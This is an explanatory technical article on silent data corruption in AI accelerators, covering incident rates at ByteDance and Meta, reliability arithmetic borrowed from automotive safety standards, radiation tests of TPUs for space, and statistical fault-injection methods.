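# Detecting Silent Data Corruption in AI Accelerators with the Methods of High-Assurance Computing

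## What silent data corruption is and how reliable computers guard against it

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that hardware produces and that no hardware or software check reports. For example, a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, and the program continues with the wrong product. Writers on fault-tolerant computing discussed the problem decades ago under names such as "undetected errors". It has become more important in the data centres that train artificial intelligence, where thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) spend weeks or months on a single calculation.

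*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers started ten training runs of a large language model on one cluster, all from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). They tracked the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and should drift downwards. In the first run the loss shot up. The second run did much the same, which would fit a bug in the code, but runs 3 and 4 passed without trouble. The loss spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at quite different steps from the earlier spikes, whereas a bug would normally strike at the same step each time. The engineers halted the training, took the suspect machines offline and found a defective GPU.

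Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data in ByteDance's clusters and compared them with healthy ones. They found no difference in exception reports, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds or temperatures. Without such signs, engineers tend to blame the software, since hardware faults are rare, and they may lose days or weeks before they suspect a chip.

### Faults, errors and failures

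Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, using definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, such as a ruined run. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error, such as a broken chip. A fault can lie dormant for a long time and becomes active only when it produces an error. Many errors never lead to a failure because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

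A component's failure is a fault for the larger system that relies on it. In the ByteDance runs, the fault was a flaw in one GPU's circuits, and the error was a wrong value inside that GPU. The GPU failed when it passed the value on. For the rest of the cluster, that value was an external fault, and the failure was the jump in the loss that the engineers finally saw.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible outcomes of a fault, using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. The fault may be masked, meaning that the program's output is unchanged. A protection mechanism may detect the error and repair it. The hardware may detect an error it can't repair, which is called a detected unrecoverable error. This usually crashes the job, but operators can plan for crashes because they make it clear that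 something broke. Finally, the output may be wrong without any detector having fired, which is silent data corruption.

A silent error can also cause a visible failure later. Zheng and colleagues describe another ByteDance job that crashed with a message about mismatched array sizes. The message led developers to look for a bug that did not exist, since the code at the point of the crash was correct. Earlier in the program, a GPU had corrupted the data that determines which part of the model handles which piece of text, and the program crashed only when it used that data.

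Dimitris Gizopoulos, who works on dependable computing at the University of Athens, objects in Computer Architecture Today to the common phrase "SDC detection" because a corruption is no longer silent once someone detects it. Engineers detect the defect and correct the error. He is right, strictly speaking, but people still use the phrase as shorthand for catching an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

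### One-off upsets and lasting defects

A transient fault is a one-time disturbance in working hardware. For example, a particle from a cosmic-ray shower can strike a memory cell and flip a bit from 0 to 1. The chip is undamaged, so repeating the calculation will almost certainly give the right result.

A persistent defect is a flaw in, or lasting damage to, one particular chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins: flaws present from the start that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in the chip's working life, and wear. Some defective chips give wrong results all the time, but many do so only occasionally because of how a chip times its operations.

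Signals in a processor travel through chains of transistors and must arrive before the next tick of the clock, when the circuit stores whatever value it finds at the end of the chain. Designers leave some spare time, or slack, but a partly degraded transistor or wire slows its signal and uses up some of it. Results stay correct as long as some slack remains. If the voltage then dips, the temperature changes or the clock speeds up, the signal can arrive too late, and the circuit stores a wrong value. Errors also depend on the workload, because a slow path causes one only when the calculation sends a changing signal along it. Similarly, a wire stuck at 0 causes an error only when the correct value is 1.

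The best-known worked example comes from an ordinary processor, not an accelerator. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced missing files in a Facebook database to a single machine whose system logs showed no errors. The fault looked random when the program ran on many cores, but when the engineers confined it to core 59, the fault occurred every time for certain inputs. The core always computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. The software used this power function to compute file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and never wrote them out.

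Most defects are less regular than that. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that bad chips in Google's data centres produce errors repeatedly, but the same workload on the same chip does not go wrong every time, because the chip's internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature differ between runs. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had raised suspicion on GPUs known to be defective. Some GPUs produced errors in every replay, others in about one replay in a hundred million.

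The two companies explain the defects differently. Mitra and colleagues attribute them to factory escapes and early-life failures, and do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to cumulative degradation under heavy use, and 40% of their cases appeared around a year after deployment. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because a chip that becomes defective after a year is still far from the end of its life, and Google's engineers might class that as an early-life failure. The ByteDance sample is also small. Under either explanation, a chip can pass every test on arrival and corrupt data later.

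How an operator should respond to an error depends on whether an upset or a defect caused it. Retrying works well for an upset, which is transient. If the chip has a persistent defect, a retry on the same chip may repeat the error, or may succeed and leave the chip in service to cause more errors. This might have happened at ByteDance if the engineers had stopped after two clean runs. Defects are also much more common. Meta (2025) puts them at roughly one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for faults from radiation. Mitra and colleagues recall that engineers spent much of the 2010s preparing for radiation, voltage swings and ageing, and did not consider defects that factory tests miss a significant cause of errors.

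### The tools of reliable computing

Mainframe makers called this branch of engineering reliability, availability and serviceability (RAS), a term IBM introduced. Reliability concerns whether results are correct, availability is the share of time the machine is up, and serviceability is how easily technicians can diagnose and repair it. A computer that runs for years without stopping but corrupts data throughout has high availability and low reliability. Aircraft and car computers use much the same tools, four of which matter most here.

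Error-correcting memory stores each block of data with a few extra bits computed from it. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit and detects two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that it is not guaranteed to catch three or more flips and does not protect against calculation errors, since the memory will preserve a wrong sum if the processor computes one.

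Lockstep detects errors in calculation by having two processors execute the same instructions at the same time while a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch means that one of them is wrong. Adding a third processor allows a majority vote on which output to keep. According to Tung and colleagues, detection takes twice the hardware or time, and correction takes three times as much.

In a self-test, a computer runs calculations with known answers at start-up or when idle, and a wrong answer reveals a faulty part. Self-testing costs far less than adding a second processor, but it finds only the faults that the test activates at the voltage and temperature at that moment.

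Fault injection is used to test the other three. Engineers deliberately cause faults in a simulated chip, in running software or in hardware under a particle beam, then observe what each fault does and whether the protections catch it. This is standard practice in automotive safety engineering.

When these tools work, they either repair corruption that would otherwise have been silent or stop the computer cleanly. Engineers call a computer "fail-stop" if it either works correctly or halts. Hochschild and colleagues (2021) write in *Cores that don't count* that most system software relies on the fiction that computers are fail-stop. The software that manages large clusters is built to survive machines that stop, and can restart their work elsewhere if the failure is detected.

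### How an accelerator trains a model

Gizopoulos thinks some speakers exaggerate the danger. He writes that the problem is real, but "it is not going to break computing". That view is hardest to defend for training, and understanding why requires a rough picture of the hardware and what it computes.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which take up 42.8% to 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads, according to figures cited by Altenbernd and colleagues. Accelerators therefore devote much of their silicon to matrix units (Nvidia calls its own "tensor cores"), which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. The numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and in smaller caches on the processor. Error-correcting codes commonly protect both. Because of this protection, Zheng and colleagues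 at ByteDance rule out memory as the source of the corruption there. The fault lay in the logic that does the computing, which these codes do not cover.

Accelerators use short, imprecise numbers to save time and space. A common format, bfloat16, has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven for the fraction, which sets its digits. The damage from a flipped bit depends on the bit's position. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the number by less than 1%. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a factor that ranges from 2 for the lowest bit to 2<sup>128</sup> for the highest. Some flips produce a value called NaN, "not a number", and nearly all arithmetic on a NaN yields another NaN.

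Short numbers also make a total depend slightly on the order of addition, because each addition rounds its result. For this reason alone, two runs of the same training job on healthy hardware will usually diverge unless engineers fix the order of every operation. Fixing the order gives the job bitwise determinism, meaning that the same inputs give outputs identical in every bit. A difference between two runs then proves that the hardware is at fault.

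In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, computes its loss, and works backwards to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and amount that the loss would change if each parameter were changed. Training then makes a small correction to every parameter. A large model needs many chips to hold it, and training needs many copies of the model to get through the data in reasonable time. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. Each set of chips that holds one copy and trains on its own share of the data is called a data-parallel group.

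The groups do not work independently. At the end of every step they add up their gradients across the whole cluster, so that all the copies make the same correction. With *N* groups whose gradients are *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>N</sub>*, and in the simplest form of training, each copy changes its parameters *w* as follows:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

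The step size is *η*. If one faulty chip adds an error *e* to its group's gradient, every copy of the model moves by an extra −*ηe*/*N*. Averaging shrinks the error, which helps if *e* is small but hardly matters if a flipped exponent bit has made it enormous. Averaging does not shrink a NaN at all, and Meta describes how one can spread from a single accelerator until the whole cluster halts. Smaller errors do less visible harm and are harder to trace. Because every copy receives the same wrong correction, the copies remain identical, and comparing them after the step does not reveal the error.

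According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later steps and cause lasting damage, and the size of the first deviation is a poor predictor of which will happen. The usual remedy is to pause training, look for the faulty chip and go back to an earlier checkpoint. This works well after a crash, but after silent corruption the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage, and restarting with the faulty chip still in the cluster could cause further corruption.

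Mainframes and car brake controllers are small enough that their makers can add a second processor and compare the two processors' outputs. Duplicating the work of a 16,000-GPU cluster would mean buying another 16,000 GPUs, or training half as fast, to guard against a few bad chips that nobody has yet identified. Which of the older tools still work, and in what form, when thousands of chips share one computation?

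## Estimating how often a fleet will corrupt data

Duplicating a computation takes about twice the compute, so an operator should first estimate how often the hardware will produce wrong results. Car makers make this kind of estimate for every brake controller, using a method set out in an international standard. They assign a failure rate to each part, subtract the failures that the protections catch, and compare the remainder with a target. The same calculation is easy to do for accelerators, but its assumptions fit them poorly.

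### The car maker's calculation

Engineers state failure rates in FIT, or failures in time. One FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation, so a chip rated at 20 FIT has a 20-in-a-billion chance of failing in any given hour. Measuring such low rates requires testing many chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, data-centre customers expect manufacturers to test thousands or tens of thousands of devices, often at high temperature, for months. Ten thousand devices accumulate about 22 million device-hours in three months, and at 10 FIT they would average only 0.2 failures. Heat makes many kinds of failure happen sooner, and engineers then convert the measured failure rate to the rate expected at normal temperatures.

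The failure rate of chips changes with age. Engineers draw it as a "bathtub curve", which starts high while weak chips fail early, flattens out, and climbs again as the survivors wear out. A single FIT figure describes the flat stretch, where the rate is constant and a three-year-old chip is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Using that figure for a chip's whole time in service assumes that factory testing removes the weak chips and that owners retire the rest before they wear out.

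The calculation also assumes that failures are independent: one failure does not make another more likely, in the same chip or elsewhere. Rates then simply add up. If *n* chips each fail at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that none of them fails in *t* hours is

*P*(no failure) = *e*<sup>−*nλt*</sup>

and the average time between failures anywhere in the group is 1/(*nλ*).

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, sorts safety functions into classes A to D, where D is the strictest and typically covers braking and steering. The chip maker Infineon explains that designers must use two percentages to assess how well the hardware's architecture copes with random failures, and must separately show that the remaining risk is low enough.

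Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* defines one percentage, the single-point fault metric, as the share of possible single defects that the circuit can tolerate, with more likely defects counting for more. The other, the latent fault metric, covers faults that do no harm until something else breaks. For example, if the circuit that compares two lockstep processors fails, the car drives on normally but has lost its protection. The metric measures how much of this hidden risk the design avoids or reveals. For class D, the usual target for single-point faults is 99%. For latent faults it is 90%, according to the engineering notes *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*.

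In Compliance, a trade magazine for electronics engineers, gives the target for the remaining risk as under 10 FIT for class D and under 100 FIT for classes B and C, and notes that the standard also permits other methods. The target covers only failures that violate a safety goal, such as "the brakes must not engage by themselves". A chip may break more often than this, because harmless faults and those that a protection catches in time don't count.

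Texas Instruments (2021) published the figures for one of its automotive chips. The raw failure rate is 19.31 FIT, nearly twice the class D target. Packaging accounts for 9.98 of this, permanent faults in the silicon for 8.13 and transient faults for 1.20. Faults that matter to safety come to 19.08 FIT, and the single-point fault metric is 80.75%, which leaves

19.08 × (1 − 0.8075) ≈ 3.67 FIT

to count towards the target. But the 10 FIT must cover every component that could violate the same safety goal, and this one chip would use up more than a third of it. The chip is also well short of 99% on single-point faults, so a designer who wanted it in a class D function would have to add checks outside the chip. Engineers describe such checks by their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that they detect. Coverage is never complete, and In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques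 for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* complains that the industry's literature does not explain the concept clearly.

### Incident rates in training fleets

The best count for accelerators comes from ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe checks that they built into the company's training software. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the checks caught 18 incidents of silent corruption:

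18 / 35,000,000 hours ≈ 514 per billion GPU-hours

Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests a similar rate. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that hardware failed every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, and that silent corruption in a GPU caused about 1.4% of these failures. That is roughly one corruption every eight days, or 300 per billion GPU-hours.

Dixit and colleagues mention that IBM set a target of 114 FIT for silent corruption in its Power4 systems. The ByteDance rate of 514 FIT is more than four times that and about fifty times the class D target of below 10 FIT. Comparing this rate with the targets is fairer than comparing a raw failure rate with them, because every incident had already escaped the hardware's own protections. If each incident could violate a safety goal, further checks would have to catch just over 98% of them to meet the class D target.

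The practical effect of a 514 FIT rate depends mostly on the number of chips. If a car's computer runs for 8,000 hours over the life of the car, its chance of an incident is 8,000 × 514 / 10<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.4%. Semiconductor Engineering puts the useful life of data-centre hardware at five or six years, against 10 to 20 for cars, but an accelerator runs around the clock. Five years is nearly 44,000 hours, which raises the chance to about 2% per chip. A training job on 10,000 such chips would have an incident every eight days on average, and only a 1 in 40 chance of running for a month without one.

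These rates are rough. With only 18 incidents, chance alone could put ByteDance's true rate anywhere between about 300 and 800. The count is more likely too low than too high, because the checks skipped some operations and ran on only a sample of others. Lei and colleagues found another faulty GPU by other means, after it had corrupted a part of the model that the checks did not cover.

The two companies also counted different things. Only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents led to a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. Meta's figure is a share of hardware failures, so it presumably leaves out corruption that nobody noticed. If so, the comparable ByteDance figure is 3 incidents in 35 million hours, or about 86 per billion, and Meta's fleet had the higher rate. The similarity between Meta's 300 and ByteDance's 514 may be a coincidence.

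### Why a constant rate misleads

The 18 incidents at ByteDance came from only 13 GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran their checks on jobs of around 10,000 GPUs. If 18 incidents fell at random on 10,000 GPUs, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that any GPU had more than one, and the chance of five repeats would be negligible. The incidents are therefore not independent, and a GPU that has corrupted data once is far more likely than other GPUs to do so again.

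Lei and colleagues reached the same conclusion by examining the hardware. They reproduced every incident on the GPU that had caused it and attributed all of them to persistent faults. During training, successive incidents on the same GPU were seconds to days apart. One GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, then corrupted data again a month later.

An average over the whole fleet hides differences between chips. If ten chips in a fleet of 10,000 are defective and the rest never corrupt data, each defective chip must run at 514,000 FIT for the fleet to average 514 FIT. That is about one incident every 81 days per defective chip. Replacing those ten chips would end the problem, whereas under the constant-rate model, replacing any ten chips would make no noticeable difference.

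The car maker's answer also depends on how incidents are distributed across chips. If all chips were alike, 0.4% of cars would have an incident in 8,000 hours. If one chip in a thousand caused every incident, only about 0.1% of cars would be affected, but each would have about four incidents. The expected number of incidents is the same in both cases, but a safety engineer would deal with them quite differently.

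ByteDance's incidents became rarer as engineers removed faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues counted 13 in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second. If the two halves had similar numbers of GPU-hours, the rate fell from about 740 to 290 incidents per billion GPU-hours. They credit the removals and are probably right, but the drop alone is weak evidence, because 18 independent incidents at a constant rate would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The repeated failures of the same GPUs are much stronger evidence that removing them helps.

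### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Removing today's defective chips would settle the matter if no new ones appeared. Zheng and colleagues tracked when the 23 defective GPUs in their study first corrupted data:

| When the corruption first appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Burn-in testing, before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of service | 25% |
| By six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

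This looks somewhat like a bathtub curve over a single year. About 12% of all cases appeared per month in the first two months, then 2 or 3% per month until the sixth month, and perhaps 7% per month after that. There is hardly any period in which a constant rate would fit. However, 40% of 23 is only nine GPUs, and these percentages are shares of the defective GPUs. Calculating a failure rate for each age would also require the number of GPUs that had reached that age.

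Zheng and colleagues report that the manufacturer traced the wear to a slow drift in the circuits' electrical resistance. A GPU's error rate usually rises after it begins to corrupt data, so even a single defective chip has no constant error rate.

Affected GPUs err at rates ranging from every replay to one replay in a hundred million, and the lower the rate, the longer a test must run to catch the fault. If a GPU errs with probability *p* in each replay, it passes *k* replays in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Catching it with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/*p* replays, which is three hundred for a GPU that errs once in a hundred replays and three hundred million for the least affected GPUs.

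Even these probabilities apply only to the workload that the engineers replayed. The GPUs failed in different kernels, the small programs that each carry out one type of operation on a GPU. The study's percentages imply that four of the 23 GPUs first erred in matrix multiplication, four in an operation used by mixture-of-experts models, three in attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, and two in each of six other kinds of kernel. Testing only matrix multiplication could therefore miss most of the faulty GPUs.

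Whether a faulty GPU gives wrong results also depends on the number format. Zheng and colleagues used six formats to test the four GPUs that had matrix-multiplication errors. Three gave wrong results in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, three did in 64-bit, and two failed in both. Those two also failed in an 8-bit integer format and in TF32, a reduced-precision format for Nvidia's tensor cores. All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16, the most common format in training, and in the other 16-bit format, so a test in bfloat16 alone would have missed every fault. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for longer numbers fail more often because they are bigger and contain more transistors. That is plausible, though four GPUs are too few to establish it.

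Finally, the errors depended on the input values. In a test of three defective GPUs, two made errors in 32-bit multiplication whatever the size of the inputs, while the third failed only within certain ranges. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU was always wrong and took fifty times as long as it should have, and another was wrong less than 1% of the time. Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs to a multiplication on one of their own faulty GPUs and also found errors only in some ranges. When they trained a small language model on that GPU 50 times with identical settings, only one run went wrong.

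A FIT figure for such a chip would therefore apply only to a particular program, number format and set of data, and it would go out of date when the model changed. A chip could run one model for months without an error, then begin corrupting data on the first day it ran another. The operator would see the incident rate jump even though the chip had not deteriorated.

### The chance that a job contains a defective chip

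Since a few chips cause most of the corruption, it makes more sense to start by estimating how many of them a job is likely to include. If a fraction *q* of chips is defective and the scheduler picks *n* chips at random, the chance that the job includes at least one defective chip is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chips in the job | One in 1,000 defective | One in 10,000 defective |
|---|---|---|
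| 8 (a typical server) | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a 10,000-chip job contains ten defective chips on average and will almost never have none. To have a 90% chance of starting the job with no defective chips, the operator would need to reduce the share of defective chips to about one in 95,000.

Meta's figure of one in 1,000 counts defective devices, not errors, and Meta does not say what period it covers. If it includes every defective device found over several years, the share in service on any given day must be lower, because Meta removes defective devices when it finds them. If it comes from a single round of testing, it leaves out defects that the tests missed or that had not yet developed.

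The company's earlier figures for ordinary processors are vaguer but of the same order. Dixit and colleagues ran a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of defective processors. That count, too, depends on how good the tests were. Dixit and colleagues stress that the rate was orders of magnitude above what simulations of radiation upsets had predicted. Processor designers had been taking their FIT figures from those simulations, so their arithmetic was sound but it estimated errors from radiation rather than from defective processors.

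ByteDance's deployment allows a cruder check. If the same 10,000 GPUs had supplied all 35 million hours, the deployment would have lasted about five months, and the 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand. The pool may have been larger, which would lower the rate. But all these GPUs had passed strict stress tests before they joined the cluster, so the 13 include only GPUs whose defects escaped screening or developed later.

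One in 1,000 is thus a reasonable planning figure for accelerators, although it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The largest jobs will almost certainly include a defective chip even if the true rate is somewhat lower. Suppose burn-in testing removes a quarter of the defective chips, in line with the share of ByteDance's cases that appeared at that stage. The rate falls to 0.75 in 1,000, and a 10,000-chip job still has a 99.9% chance of including at least one. Smaller jobs are more sensitive to the rate. A 1,000-chip job probably contains a defective chip if the rate is one in 1,000, but probably doesn't if it is one in 10,000.

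An operator cannot predict how often errors will occur from the share of defective chips alone. Ten defective GPUs that each err once in a hundred million replays might do no harm during an entire training run, whereas a single GPU that errs on every replay could ruin the run within minutes. The operator needs separate estimates of how many chips are defective, how quickly new defects appear, and how often each defective chip errs on its current workload. The first two can come only from fleet records, and the third changes with the workload. The overall rate of 514 per billion hours is useful for budgeting, such as deciding how many engineers to keep on call, but it is a poor guide to which chips to trust.

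### Accelerators in orbit

The older statistics describe AI accelerators rather well in one place, which is space. Google's Project Suncatcher aims to run TPUs on solar-powered satellites, outside the atmosphere that shields chips on the ground from most radiation. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of what that radiation would do. A Trillium TPU, the sixth generation of Google's chip, ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, while in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis.

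Radiation can damage a chip gradually, as electric charge builds up in its insulating layers. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a shielded chip in the intended orbit to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The memory stacks began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad. In the other tests, the accumulated dose caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried on a single chip.

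Bit flips from single particles turned out to be the larger problem. The processor's logic and on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts. While running the transformer, the TPU silently corrupted a result about once per 17 rad, with averages between 14.4 and 20 rad depending on the workload. A dose of 1 rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so it took roughly 130 million protons per square centimetre to cause one corruption. At the orbital dose,

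150 rad per year / 17 rad ≈ 9 silent corruptions per chip per year

or about a million FIT. This is some 2,000 times the rate in ByteDance's clusters. A 10,000-chip training job would suffer a corruption every six minutes instead of every eight days. The high-bandwidth memory added a detected unrecoverable error about once per 44 rad.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the rate of silent errors is probably acceptable for answering queries. At one query per second, that rate would corrupt about one answer in three million. They leave open how it would affect training, where an error can persist from one step to the next.

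The rate of radiation-induced errors is far higher but much easier to work with. Particles strike good chips and bad chips alike, usually without lasting damage. One upset is therefore little help in predicting where the next will occur, and for a given dose the number of errors grows in proportion to the number of chips. The experiment relied on this proportionality. At the beam's lowest intensity, a TPU received a year's worth of orbital radiation in 75 minutes, and at the highest in nine seconds. No comparable shortcut exists for persistent defects, because nobody knows in advance which program and numbers will expose them.

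The assumptions are still only approximately true in space. The dose varies along an orbit and during solar storms, and a storm can strike a whole group of satellites at once. The beam also consisted of protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei that can deposit much more energy in a circuit. Errors may also start outside the accelerator. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports silent output errors and loss of service in a small image-recognition system exposed to protons. All nine recorded episodes began under a wide beam that also hit the memory and other circuitry on the board, and none under a narrower beam centred on the processor.

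Satellites will also carry TPUs with persistent defects, and no technician can replace them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spares. Finding the defective chips could be harder than on the ground, because a defect that corrupts data a few times a year would be difficult to pick out among nine random upsets. An operator would have to look for chips that err significantly more often than the others or that repeat the same error.

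Where the rate is known and fairly predictable, engineers can tune their protections to it. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends software that uses the risk at each point in the orbit and the faults it has measured to adjust how often it saves checkpoints, repairs memory and duplicates calculations.

Google has begun to collect such measurements. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a prototype carrying four TPUs went into orbit on 1 October 2026 for a mission that Google hopes will last a year, and that two more satellites are due to follow in 2027. On 30 October, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in space. If the beam tests are right, four TPUs running continuously would silently corrupt about 35 results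 in a year. The prototype's TPUs run for only 15 minutes at a time because they are hard to cool, so the mission may produce only a handful of errors to check the estimate against.

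## Injecting faults to learn what corruption looks like and what it does

Engineers cause faults on purpose to learn what a corrupted result looks like and how much harm it does. They record what follows, usually in a campaign of thousands of separate runs. The incident rate doesn't provide this information, and waiting for real incidents would take too long, since ByteDance's checks caught only 18 in 35 million GPU-hours.

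### How a campaign works

A campaign starts with a fault model, a simplified account of what breaks. Engineers often model permanent damage as a stuck-at fault, in which one wire always carries 0 or always carries 1. They usually model a particle strike as one bit flipping once. A late signal would be a better model of many intermittent defects, but Tung and colleagues point out that commercial chip simulators generally don't support such faults.

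Engineers run the workload once without a fault and keep the output, which they call the golden result. Then they rerun it many times, each time with a single fault in a different place. Tung and colleagues count a run as a hang if it takes more than twice the fault-free time, and as a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware raises an alarm. In all other runs, they compare the output memory with the golden result to separate masked faults from silent corruption.

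Even a small system has too many possible faults to try them all, so engineers inject a random sample. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009):

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*<sup>2</sup>(*N* − 1) / (*t*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* depends on the desired confidence (2.58 for 99%), and *p* is the share of faults that cause a failure. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so engineers set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

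Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to ResNet-20, a small image classifier. It has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, and every bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence,

17,174,144 / (1 + 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 17,174,143 / (2.58<sup>2</sup> × 0.25)) ≈ 16,625

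Checking the sampling method by injecting all 17 million faults took about 37 days. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the system. A second network, with 141 million possible faults, needed only 14 more injections than the first.

A sample of this size can estimate the failure rate of the whole network, but it is poorly suited to ranking the parts. Only 27 of the 16,625 faults would land in ResNet-20's first layer, so the margin of error there could be as wide as 25 percentage points. The formula also assumes that every fault has the same chance of causing a failure, but that chance varies by layer and bit. Ruospo and colleagues needed 307,650 injections for a one-point margin in each layer, and 4.9 million for the same margin at each bit position in each layer. They cut the larger figure to 207,837 by estimating beforehand which bits would matter. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces the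 number of injections by grouping faults according to the values they strike, and the reduction is greater for larger models.

### Estimating diagnostic coverage

Car-chip makers run campaigns to find out what share of dangerous faults their protections catch. Efody, in *Whose fault is it?*, describes the procedure for transient faults. Engineers flip randomly chosen signals at random moments and follow each flip through the circuit. Some flips die out. Others reach a safety-critical output, either because no protection covers that part of the chip (a single-point fault) or because the protection there missed them (a residual fault). Diagnostic coverage with respect to residual faults is then

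*DC* = (1 − *λ*<sub>RF</sub> / *λ*) × 100%

where *λ* is the component's total fault rate and *λ*<sub>RF</sub> the rate of residual faults. If all the sampled signals are equally likely to fail, *λ*<sub>RF</sub>/*λ* is simply the share of injected faults that slipped through. With *n* injections and a share *q* slipping through, the standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

Suppose the target is 99% coverage and a team injects 10,000 faults. If 150 slip through, coverage is 98.5% with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. That is clearly below the target, so the team must improve the design. If 105 slip through, coverage is 98.95% with a standard error of 0.10 points, and the team must inject more faults to tell whether the chip meets the target. Efody therefore advises designers to weigh adding protection against doing more analysis, because a chip that comfortably exceeds its target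 needs far fewer injections.

ISO 26262 recommends doing this analysis on the gate-level design, the full list of logic gates and the wires between them. That design exists only late in a project, when any problems the analysis finds are expensive to fix. The car maker at least knows which program the chip will run, but an accelerator's owner may train a quite different model next year. The accelerator's coverage figure holds only for the workloads in the campaign.

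### Gates, software and beams

Gate-level simulation follows a fault through the actual circuit, but it is far too slow to simulate the training of a language model. Software injection changes values in a program running on a real chip. It is fast enough for training, but the engineer has to decide what an error looks like. A particle beam causes real faults in hardware, including parts that injection software can't reach. But the engineer sees the wrong output and usually not where the fault began, and beams mostly cause one-off upsets, so they are little help in studying persistent defects.

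Injecting faults in software is faster than simulating the hardware in detail, but it can give different results. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 programs with software injection on one GPU and with a detailed simulation of the registers and caches of a closely matched one, using 3,000 single-bit flips per experiment. The simulations took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for software injection. The two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 42% of all pairs. For LUD, which factorises matrices, software injection gave a 74% chance of silent corruption, while the simulation gave an extremely low silent-error rate. Software injection always changes a value that the program has just computed, whereas many hardware faults hit a bit that the program isn't using.

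The two methods also gave different results on whether running a program three times and taking a vote eliminates silent errors. None remained under software injection, but some did in the hardware simulation. Yang and colleagues deliberately simulated a GPU without error-correcting memory, so the rates don't apply to data-centre GPUs. Still, the difference in rankings suggests that software injection may mislead people deciding which part of a workload to protect.

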